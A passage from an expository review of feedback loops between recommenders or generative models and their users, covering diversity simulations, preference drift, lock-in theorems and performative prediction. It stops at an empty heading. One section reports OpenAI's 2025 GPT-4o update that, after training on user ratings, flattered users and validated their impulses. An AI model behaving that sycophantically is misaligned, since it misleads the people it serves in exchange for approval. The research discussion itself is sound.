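Researchers seldom test remedies over repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that did so, in simulation or with live users. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as clicks, not fairness. The review also cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model. This is a serious omission because, according to Stoecker and colleagues, some methods that reduce bias at first have failed in simulations with many retraining rounds.

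### Individual variety and collective concentration

Simulations of feedback loops often seem to contradict each other about whether recommenders narrow people's choices. Winecoff and colleagues point out that this is partly because some studies measure how narrow one person's choices become over time, while others measure how similar different people's choices become. A recommender could broaden each shopper's choices and still make shoppers more alike by introducing them all to the same new products.

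*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) measures both in a simulated online shop. It starts from the real purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories and simulates 24 months, retraining the recommender at the end of each month. Its *adoption rate* setting is the probability that a shopper picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing unaided.

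The study measures diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few items. When the adoption rate rose from zero to full, the average shopper's purchases were more evenly spread by the end of the simulation, with a coefficient 11 to 35 percent lower, depending on the algorithm. The lightest tenth of buyers hardly changed. For most algorithms, however, the purchases of all shoppers together became more concentrated, and collective diversity fell by up to 28 percent. The paper cites a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that found the same combination on a retail platform.

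The effect on similarity between shoppers varied much more. With LightGCN, an algorithm that spreads information through the network of shoppers and products, similarity at full adoption was up to 110 percent higher than with no recommendations. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and sales of everything else stalled. With NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate algorithm tested, similarity fell by up to 33 percent. The NeuMF result qualifies the earlier finding that every non-random recommender makes people more alike, although Chaney and colleagues compared each recommender with an ideal one, while the retail simulation compared it with no recommendations.

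The coefficient behind the gain in individual diversity covers only the categories a person has bought. Someone who buys only coffee and vitamins, in equal amounts, scores a perfect 0. A lower score can therefore mean that shoppers are dividing their purchases more evenly among familiar products without trying anything new.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) return to the question in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, with eight algorithms and a second dataset, of music listening on Last.fm. The effects on the group again depended on both the algorithm and the data. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the collective Gini coefficient for Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 at full adoption, and the average similarity between shoppers more than doubled. On Last.fm, which has far more items relative to users, no algorithm increased similarity by more than about 15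 percent.

Their main result is that individual diversity declined in every case when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed the same population from month to month. When they compared different adoption rates at the end of the simulation, they again found that more use of recommendations often went with more individual diversity. A platform could therefore show that heavy users of its recommendations have more varied habits than light users, even as the habits of both groups become less varied.

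Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline to the feedback loop. However, the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where no purchase came from a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused it there. The model of unaided choice is a more likely cause. It draws 40 percent of the options a person considers from their own past favourites and another 40 percent from the currently most popular products, so habits and bestsellers reinforce themselves even without a recommender.

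This model of unaided choice also makes it harder to treat the retail simulations as evidence about confounding alone. A product's appeal in these simulations depends partly on how often people have bought it, so successful recommendations can change what shoppers later choose for themselves. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues instead keeps each item's utility to a user fixed.

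## What happens when the users change along with the system?

A recommendation may slightly change a real user's tastes, which some simulations hold fixed, and the next recommendation then responds to the changed tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) worked out conditions under which this loop moves a user's interests arbitrarily far from where they began, and they call such a loop *degenerate*.

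### Interests that drift without limit

In their model, $\mu_t(a)$ is a person's interest in item $a$ at time $t$, positive for things the person likes and negative for things they dislike. An item can be a single article or a whole category. The distance $\|\mu_t - \mu_0\|$ combines the changes in all items since the start, by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. There are two versions of degeneracy, both of which must hold with probability one:

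$$\text{weak: } \limsup_{t\to\infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\| = \infty \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \lim_{t\to\infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\| = \infty$$

Under weak degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any given limit but may repeatedly fall back below it. Under strong degeneracy, the distance eventually stays above any given limit.

The theorems concern one item that the recommender shows again and again. Each showing changes the person's interest by a partly random amount, $\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + f(\mu_t, \xi_t)$, where $\xi_t$ is noise. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only a threshold $\mu_\circ$ such that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above the threshold and some chance of falling when it is below:

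$$P(f(\mu,\xi) > 0) > 0 \ \text{ for } \mu \ge \mu_\circ, \qquad P(f(\mu,\xi) < 0) > 0 \ \text{ for } \mu \le \mu_\circ$$

Strong degeneracy also requires that no step exceeds some fixed size, and that the average step is greater than some $\varepsilon > 0$ when $\mu$ is very high and less than $-\varepsilon$ when $\mu$ is very low. The second condition means that, on average, each showing makes people who already love something love it more and people who hate it hate it more.

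The weak condition is mild enough to cover people most of us would call stable. Suppose a reader's interest in crime stories always tends back towards a baseline, but with normally distributed noise. Their interest always has some chance of rising, so the theorem applies even if the reader spends nearly all their time close to the baseline. Strong degeneracy is closer to what worries people about manipulation.

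### Five recommenders and one simulated person

Jiang and colleagues simulated one person, 100 items and a recommender that shows five items at each step. They ran each recommender for 5,000 steps and averaged the results over 30 runs. The person's interest in an item, $\mu$, starts between −1 and 1, and the chance of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. Clicking on item $a$ changes the person's interest in it by $\delta(a)$, and ignoring it changes that interest by $-\delta(a)$. Each $\delta(a)$ is drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

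| Recommender | Which five items it shows | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest $\delta$ | Fastest |
| Oracle | Those the person currently likes most, known exactly | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates, after a random draw from its beliefs about each | Third |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Those with the highest click rates, plus a bonus for rarely shown items | Fourth |
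| Random | Any five | Slowest |

The paper plots these speeds without listing them, but the settings indicate their scale. The Optimal Oracle shows the same five items 5,000 times each, which can change the person's interest in each by almost 50. The random recommender shows each item only about 250 times, which can change interest in that item by at most about 2.5.

Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item tends to plus or minus infinity in this setup, but this happens only for items with a positive $\delta$. If $\delta$ is negative, clicking lowers interest and ignoring raises it, so interest keeps returning towards zero, as with a reader who tires of a topic and later misses it. About half of the items have a negative $\delta$. The error probably doesn't affect the ranking, since every recommender except the random one soon settled on strongly reinforcing items.

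### Why better predictions can speed up the drift

The Oracle has access to the person's exact interests and shows only the items they like most. The person clicks on these items, which raises their interest and keeps the same items at the top of the list. A less accurate recommender would fill some of its five places with items that the person ignores or that hardly affect them. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue that greater accuracy speeds up degeneration when the recommender always shows its top predictions. Their simulation doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the two algorithms that have to learn the person's interests also explore.

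The gap between the Oracle and the Optimal Oracle matters more for anti-manipulation objectives. The Oracle is given the person's current preferences, while the Optimal Oracle is given how much each item will change them, which is what developers train a human-dynamics model to predict. Each successful refit of that model therefore makes the policy better at changing people, unless the objective includes an anti-manipulation penalty, in which case the policy can use the same information to avoid the most influential items. An operator who improves the model has to be confident that the penalty works.

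In Jiang and colleagues' results, the Optimal Oracle pushed some interests far below zero. This suggests that it doesn't maximise long-run clicks, although they say it does that too. If a person mildly dislikes an item with a large $\delta$ at first, each showing makes them dislike it more, and the Optimal Oracle keeps showing it. A recommender that maximised clicks would choose items with a large $\delta$ that the person already liked.

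### Why exploration can speed it up too

In another test, the researchers added random noise to the Oracle's scores before it picked its top five. A little noise sped up the drift. Without noise, the Oracle keeps showing roughly the five items that the person liked most at the start, even if those items have little influence. Noise occasionally lets in other items. If one of them has a large $\delta$ and the person likes it at all, their interest in it climbs quickly until it stays in the top five permanently. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again, because the recommender then spread its choices over many items.

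Exploration can therefore improve the data for refitting and still harm people, if the policy uses what it learns to increase engagement. Even fully random recommendations caused some drift in this simulation, as they did in the news environment that Farquhar and colleagues used. This is a problem for an objective that takes random recommendations as its baseline, because it would not penalize any drift that random exposure causes.

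Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that the recommender doesn't have to show any one item very often. They let the catalogue grow to $100 + 5t^{\eta}$ items after $t$ steps. Over 10,000 steps, drift under the random and UCB recommenders seemed to stop at $\eta = 0.5$, though UCB's curve still tilted slightly upwards. Thompson sampling needed $\eta = 1$, and growth did not stop the drift under either oracle. Even under the random recommender, drift may not have stopped at $\eta = 0.5$, because the number of times it shows one of the original items keeps growing, roughly with $\sqrt{t}$.

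If crime stories influence readers as a category, a new crime story amounts to showing the same item again. In that case, a news app's constant supply of new articles only looks like the recommended remedy.

### What the proofs assume about people

The model has a single person, whose interest in an item changes only when the recommender shows that item. Interest in one item does not affect interest in another, and the person does not talk to anyone else. The strong theorem also assumes that extreme interests reinforce themselves, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

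An appendix to the paper shows that the long-run outcome depends heavily on $k$ when interest follows the rule $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. If $k$ is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at equilibrium. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$, however often the recommender shows the item.

If $b = 0$ and interest starts at 1, then with $k = 0.1$ interest is 1.1 after one showing and about 117 after fifty. With $k = -0.1$, it is 0.9 after one showing and about 0.005 after fifty. A human-dynamics model with the wrong sign for $k$ could therefore predict the next click fairly well and still be completely wrong about the long run. Jiang and colleagues did not estimate $k$ for real people, and they acknowledge that designers typically do not know how users' interests evolve.

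### A generative model that retrains on what people pick

A recommender can only choose from its catalogue, whereas a generative model can make more of whatever people select. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, by Wei, Xie, Zhu and Zhang, analyzes the long-run outcome of this kind of loop when users' preferences also change.

Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of the model's output that is of type $x$, such as pictures of cats. A list of numbers $\varphi(x)$ describes the features of each type, and a vector $w_t$ describes what users currently like. The reward from an output is the dot product $w_t \cdot \varphi(x)$. In each round, users see $K$ candidates and pick one, with odds that rise exponentially with reward. A setting $\tau$ controls how sharply they discriminate. The developer trains the next model on a mixture of users' picks and *reference data*, which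 come from outside the loop:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\, H_t(x)\, p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\, r(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of synthetic data, $r(x)$ is the proportion of the reference data that is of type $x$, and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of type $x$. When $K$ is very large, $H_t(x)$ is $e^{\tau w_t \cdot \varphi(x)}$ divided by the average of that quantity over the model's output. Preferences then move a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average features of the new output, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$:

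$$w_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big[(1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})\big]$$

The projection keeps the length of $w$ at or below 1.

**Lock-in without reference data.** If $\eta = 1$, any single type can take over permanently. The model produces nothing else, users have come to like exactly that, and neither has any reason to change. The lock-in theorem says when a type $x_i$ will take over. Let $\gamma$ be its smallest reward advantage over any other type once preferences fully match it. If $w_0$ is within $\gamma/4$ of $\varphi(x_i)$ and the other types start with a small enough share of the output, at most some $\varepsilon$, then

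$$1 - p_t(x_i) \le \left(\frac{\lambda}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^t \big(1 - p_0(x_i)\big)$$

The factor $\lambda$ depends on how strongly users' choices suppress less rewarding types. The conditions keep the fraction in brackets below 1, so the combined share of all other types shrinks towards zero and preferences converge on $\varphi(x_i)$.

Wei and colleagues describe this as a win for a type with an initial advantage, but the theorem requires that advantage to be very large. One of its conditions is that $\varepsilon$ is less than $\gamma/8$. If the types have no features in common, $\gamma$ is 1, so the winner must already make up more than 87.5 percent of the output.

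**One equilibrium with enough reference data.** The second theorem gives a condition under which the starting point stops mattering:

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The constants limit how much one round of retraining can magnify a difference in outputs ($L_p$) or in preferences ($L_w$). If the condition holds, each round brings runs from any two starting points closer together, and all runs converge on the same outputs and preferences.

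The condition is extremely strict when users choose decisively. At $\tau = 5$, the value in the main experiments, it allows a synthetic share of only about one part in ten billion. The case $\tau = 0$ shows that the condition is also far stricter than necessary. Users then pick at random, so their choices favour no type, but the theorem still requires reference data to make up more than five sixths of the total. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analysed a language-model loop of this simpler kind and found that any constant share of real data is enough. With 90 percent synthetic data, the gap between the model and the real data shrinks by a tenth each round, assuming perfect training on unlimited data.

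Whether the developer discards old synthetic data affects how quickly the gap shrinks. In Hardt's analysis, if every batch stays in the training pool and a tenth of each new batch is real, the gap eventually shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

Even if there is only one equilibrium, it may not be a good one. In the second update equation, preferences stop changing only when $w$ equals the average features of the model's output. At equilibrium, people like whatever the mixture of reference data and their own selections has taught the model to produce, and their original preferences have no influence. Reference data can preserve variety in this model, but partly by determining what people come to like. An anti-manipulation objective that valued outputs by initial preferences could give this equilibrium a low score.

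### Experiments with images and text

Wei and colleagues tested the theory with image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In the main experiment, the model generated 10,000 images per round, simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers retrained the model on a mixture of the selections and real images (the reference data). When the users initially wanted only aeroplanes and there was no reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent of the output to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the users initially wanted cats, cats came to dominate the output. With 90 percent reference data, the classes stayed close to equal shares whether users started out wanting aeroplanes or cats. With half reference data, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50 percent, roughly as one would expect if users picked aeroplanes whenever they could.

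The lock-in here started from a 10 percent share, well outside the range the theorem covers. It was also slower than the equations predict. If only aeroplanes earn any reward, their share should rise from 10 to about 94 percent in a single round when $\tau = 5$ and $K$ is very large. Wei and colleagues note that real training does not reproduce the training mixture exactly, which may explain the difference.

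These experiments are also a weak test of changing preferences. The main runs used $\beta = 0.01$, so after 20 rounds at least 82 percent of the original preference vector remained ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$). The loop mostly amplified a preference the researchers had given the users at the start. In the runs with 90 percent reference data, the outputs became similar, but one group of users still mainly wanted aeroplanes and the other cats. The experiments therefore did not test the theorem's prediction that preferences also converge. In a run with $\beta = 0.3$, preferences first moved towards the varied output, which weakened the selection pressure and delayed the lock-in.

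For text, the researchers used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news items in four categories. When users initially preferred sport and there was no reference data, sport exceeded 90 percent of the output by round ten. Science and technology came to dominate in the same way when users preferred that category. The text results fluctuated more, and GPT-2 did not produce the four categories in equal shares even when all its training data was balanced across them.

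The paper also describes a method for choosing cheap reference data to keep certain types of data above a minimum share. For images, the method kept all four protected classes above their 8 percent target. For text, the researchers adjusted it to account for GPT-2's imperfect learning, but world news still reached only 14 percent, below its 15 percent target.

Throughout, Wei and colleagues simulate the selections from the users' exact preference vector, which the developer in the model never has to estimate. Using a human-dynamics model's estimates instead would add another source of error, which they leave for future work.

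### When the population changes instead of the people

Logged preferences can also shift because different people are using the system. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes an *individual feedback loop*, in which decisions change a person's characteristics, from a *sampling feedback loop*, in which decisions change each group's share of the data.

Suppose a news app has 1,000 readers. Half have an interest of 0.8 in partisan commentary and half 0.2, for an average of 0.5. If 250 of the less interested readers leave, the average rises to 0.6 although nobody has changed their mind. A human-dynamics model fitted to monthly averages would wrongly show a change in preferences. A model fitted to individual readers' data would avoid this error, but it would have less and less data on the kind of reader who leaves.

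*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a language model trains on its own outputs and the group it serves less well supplies fewer prompts each round. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B continued news articles while the researchers steadily reduced the share of left-leaning ones. An unbiased model would write right-leaning continuations about 50 percent of the time. After three rounds of training on its own text, the model's share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56 to 71 percent. When it trained on real articles instead, with the same decline in left-leaning articles, the share rose only to 60 percent. Most of the increase therefore came from training on the model's own text. Keeping data from earlier rounds slowed the growth of this bias but did not reverse it.

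The researchers set the changes in group shares by hand because they had no access to user data from a live system. The experiment shows how a model responds if some users withdraw, but not whether users would actually withdraw.

### Diversity in real chatbot conversations

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a feedback loop between people and language models in real conversations. They propose that the loop works through double counting. A chatbot learns opinions from its users, who treat its answers as independent evidence and become more confident. The chatbot then learns from their increased confidence. In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people consult one AI system. The system gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the system's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2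 > 1$, the group becomes permanently confident in a false belief. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

The data came from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year through a third-party website. The researchers used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is higher when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be farther apart in the tree. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

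Qiu and colleagues then checked whether diversity began to fall faster when the website switched to a newer version of a model. They used a *regression kink design*, which tests for a sudden change in a trend's slope. If the slope changed on that date and nothing else explains it, the switch probably caused the change.

On the main measure, the slope turned significantly downwards at all three switches with enough data. Other results were less consistent. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six diversity measures fell significantly. Over the whole period, diversity on these value-laden topics fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures indicated a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two were significant, and the main measure was not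 ($p = 0.07$).

Even a clear kink would not show that retraining on users' opinions caused it. A new version can differ in its abilities, style and refusals, any of which could change what people ask. OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat conversations at all, so the argument depends on these users resembling ChatGPT users in general. There are also only three switches, and other events could have coincided with them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem of confounding over time, describe their evidence as early-stage and call for randomised experiments.

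The study shows that the range of value-related concepts in people's messages can change around the time a model changes. Their beliefs may not have changed, though, since someone can ask about fewer moral questions without becoming less open-minded. The study also has no human-dynamics model, so it can't show whether refitting one would have detected the change.

### User ratings and a flattering chatbot

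A clearer case of user feedback affecting a live system comes from OpenAI. In late April 2025, the company released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the problem.

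The usual tests missed the sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for it. Most offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. This resembles the problem with testing a recommender on its own log, because approval ratings can't show whether approval is the right target.

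The case shows that training on user feedback can push a widely used system in a direction its developer does not want, while users' immediate reactions make the change look like an improvement. It doesn't show that users' preferences changed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But neither statement reports any measurement of such changes, and the update was live for only a few days. OpenAI also described no model of how users' preferences respond to the chatbot, so the episode is evidence about the danger of optimising for approval, not about whether refitting such a model would have caught the problem.

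## When does repeated retraining settle, and is the settled model right?

Some of the loops described so far diverge and others settle. Research on *performative prediction*, which studies learning when deploying a model changes its future data, gives general conditions for settling. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges borrowers a high interest rate because its model predicts a risk of default. The high rate makes default more likely, and the bank then trains its next model on defaults that the previous one helped to cause.

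The theory is built around the *distribution map* $D(\theta)$, the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. For the news app, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the human-dynamics model. $D(\theta)$ then covers the rest of the loop, from optimising the policy to logging what readers pick. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts a logged interaction $z$. Refitting on the newest log alone is called *repeated risk minimisation*:

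$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it on the data it induces leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss of all the models the operator could deploy, when each is scored on the data it induces. A stable model is the best fit to its own data, but a different model might induce different data and fit that data better.

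### Lower error from more predictable people

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the chance of a positive outcome is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the effect of $X$ that does not depend on the model and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence. The model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the loss is the squared error. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

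Suppose the outcome is a click, $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. Without the model's influence, readers would click on an article with $X = 1$ 70 percent of the time. Under the stable model they click 76.7 percent of the time, as the model predicts. Under the optimal model they click 80 percent of the time, although the model predicts 90 percent. The optimal model still has the lower expected loss, 0.170 against 0.179, because a click with an 80 percent chance is less uncertain than one with a 76.7 percent chance.

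The performatively optimal model therefore gets its lower error by making people easier to predict. This makes performative optimality a bad goal for a human-dynamics model, because an operator who searched for it would reward the kind of influence that an anti-manipulation objective is meant to discourage.

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, nevertheless count the gap as a failure of retraining. In their example, a higher prediction makes outcomes both higher on average and more variable. Retraining gets the average right, but its loss exceeds the minimum by a fraction $\sigma^2/(1-\mu)^2$ of that minimum, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the amounts by which one extra unit of prediction raises the average and the spread. If both are 0.5, the loss is twice the minimum. The optimal model has a lower loss because it makes outcomes less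 variable, although it gets the average wrong. That may suit someone who only wants small errors, but an operator who wants to know how people respond needs the correct average.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem depends on three constants. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance $s$ apart, their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon s$, measured by the average distance data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, so a large $\gamma$ means the loss rises steeply away from the best fit. The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change.

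Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that results from refitting on the data $\theta$ induces. For any two models,

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the fraction is below 1 and every refit brings the two models closer together. There is then exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. For the squared error of a single predicted number, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the condition holds when moving the prediction by one unit moves the outcomes by less than one unit. If the outcomes move by half a unit, ten refits reduce the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold.

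Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is not met. For example, if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the model's parameter can alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the model influences the data.

A second theorem limits the distance between a stable model and an optimal one:

$$\|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\| \;\le\; \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

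$L_z$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. When a model has little influence, the two models are close together. This reassures an operator who wants accurate predictions of the next log, but both models could still be wrong about what people would do under a random recommender.

The theorems also fit the anti-manipulation loop poorly. They require a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, and the loss of a transformer, such as the one Carroll and colleagues trained, is not. They further require a fixed distribution map, meaning that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. If last year's policy has changed readers' preferences, deploying the same model this year will produce different data.

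With limited data, the model doesn't settle exactly, even when the conditions hold. Kabra and Patel analysed a simple case in which raising the prediction by one unit raises the average outcome by $\mu$, and the operator collects the same number of observations before every refit. The model keeps fluctuating around the stable point because each refit carries over part of the previous one's sampling error. At $\mu = 0.8$, the expected squared error from sampling is eventually about 2.8 times that of a single fit. Collecting more data each round removes the fluctuation, as does gradually increasing a penalty on changes to the model.

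### A small change in the model can flip the policy

The sensitivity condition is especially hard to meet when the model affects the data through an optimised policy. For the reader in the earlier table, local news scored 1.6 and partisan commentary 1.3 with the correct baseline estimate, compared with 1.3 and 1.7 with the wrong one. If the model's estimate is a fraction $q$ of the way from the correct one to the wrong one, local news scores $1.6 - 0.3q$ and partisan commentary scores $1.3 + 0.4q$, so partisan commentary scores higher once $q$ exceeds about 0.43.

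At $q = 0.42$, the best policy shows this reader only local news, and at $q = 0.44$ it shows only partisan commentary. This tiny change in the model replaces the entire log. Any smaller step across the tie would do the same, so no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the condition.

Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which retraining never settles. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Real decisions often have such thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from public schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

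Even without jumps, a stable model can be impractical to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is *PPAD-hard* in general, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game. That problem probably has no efficient algorithm.

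The operator can remove the jump by making the policy less decisive. Suppose the app shows the reader partisan commentary with probability $1/(1+e^{-5g})$, where $g$ is the commentary's score minus the local news score. Moving $q$ from 0.42 to 0.44 then raises commentary's share only from 49 to 51 percent. However, a correct model no longer prevents all the harm. At $q = 0$, local news scores clearly higher, but 18 percent of what the reader sees is still partisan commentary.

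### Retraining the policy directly

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for repeated retraining of the policy itself. In their framework, deploying a policy changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces.

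They add a *regulariser* to the objective, a penalty that is smallest when the policy spreads its visits evenly over states and actions. The penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared visit frequencies, and retraining converges if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\kappa)^4}$$

$S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions, and $\kappa$ is the discount factor, which sets how much the next reward counts relative to the current one. With only ten states, sensitivities of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda$ has to be about two million, which would make the penalty almost completely outweigh the reward.

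In their experiments, retraining converged with much weaker regularisation than the theorem requires. One agent repeatedly retrained its policy for steering an actor across a small grid, while other agents adapted to that policy and could override its moves. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining converged when the other agents responded gradually but not when they responded abruptly. With a fixed, moderately gradual response, it converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough. The theorem's threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much regularisation a real system needs, although stronger regularisation did help retraining converge, as the theorem predicts.

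A stable policy may also earn less reward than the best possible one. In an example from the same paper, a policy chooses action A with probability $\theta$ and otherwise chooses B. The reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for A and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for B. Always choosing B is stable and earns an average of $\tfrac12$ per step. Choosing A a quarter of the time earns $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$, because choosing A more often increases the reward for B. This policy is optimal but not stable, because once the environment has adapted to it, B gives more reward than A at every step.

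A performatively optimal recommender would exploit the effects of its own deployment. If its reward were engagement, this would be slow manipulation. Searching for such a recommender could be useful if the reward were instead a correctly computed anti-manipulation objective, because that objective would also count the harm from those effects.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first method that finds a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. It deploys pairs of slightly altered policies, measures each one's value in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better ones. The guarantee holds only if the regulariser outweighs the environment's response and every state keeps occurring with some minimum frequency. In a simulation, the method reached higher values than repeated retraining.

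This method would be hard to run on people because each evaluation would require deploying an altered policy and waiting for readers to respond. The number of evaluations also grows roughly with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many. The method also has to measure the reward. An anti-manipulation reward depends partly on the human-dynamics model, so an error in that model would carry over into the supposedly optimal policy.

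### Mixtures of past models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem of jumps in a different way. They let the operator pick one of several models at random for each deployment, and call this mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture induces. They prove that a learner can always reach a stable mixture, however people respond to the predictions.

The proof uses *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. This guarantee holds even when the data are chosen in response to the algorithm's models, so it covers data from people who respond to a model. The mixture consists of all the models the algorithm has produced.

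One such algorithm, for strongly convex losses, refits the model on all the logs so far instead of only the newest. In the threshold example, refitting on only the newest logs makes the predictions jump between extremes forever. With all the logs, if the first outcome is 1, the predictions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half with smaller and smaller swings.

The bound on the remaining instability is proportional to $(\ln T + 1)/T$ after $T$ rounds. With monthly refits, the bound would fall to 29 percent of its initial value after a year and about 5 percent after ten. In a companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers use other algorithms to find stable mixtures in fewer deployments.

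Farina and Perdomo extend the guarantee to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which would cover readers still influenced by earlier rounds. In that case, the guarantee applies to the sequence of models deployed. But it still compares models only on the data that the loop produced, and the known no-regret algorithms they use need convex or similarly well-behaved losses. They also point out that, in some worst cases from earlier work, stable solutions have the highest possible loss on the data they induce.

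Mixtures achieve less for policies. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is *locally* stable if no alternative looks better when its choices are weighted by how often the deployed policies visit each state. It is *globally* stable if no alternative would earn more in the environments the mixture produces, even by leading to states that the deployed policies seldom reach. Mandal proved that a learner can reach local stability however the environment responds. But in one example, where the only reward is at the end of a chain of states, every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

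A news recommendation policy could look optimal when judged on the reading histories it produces, even though a very different sequence of articles would have worked better over several months.

### Retraining towards a stable signal

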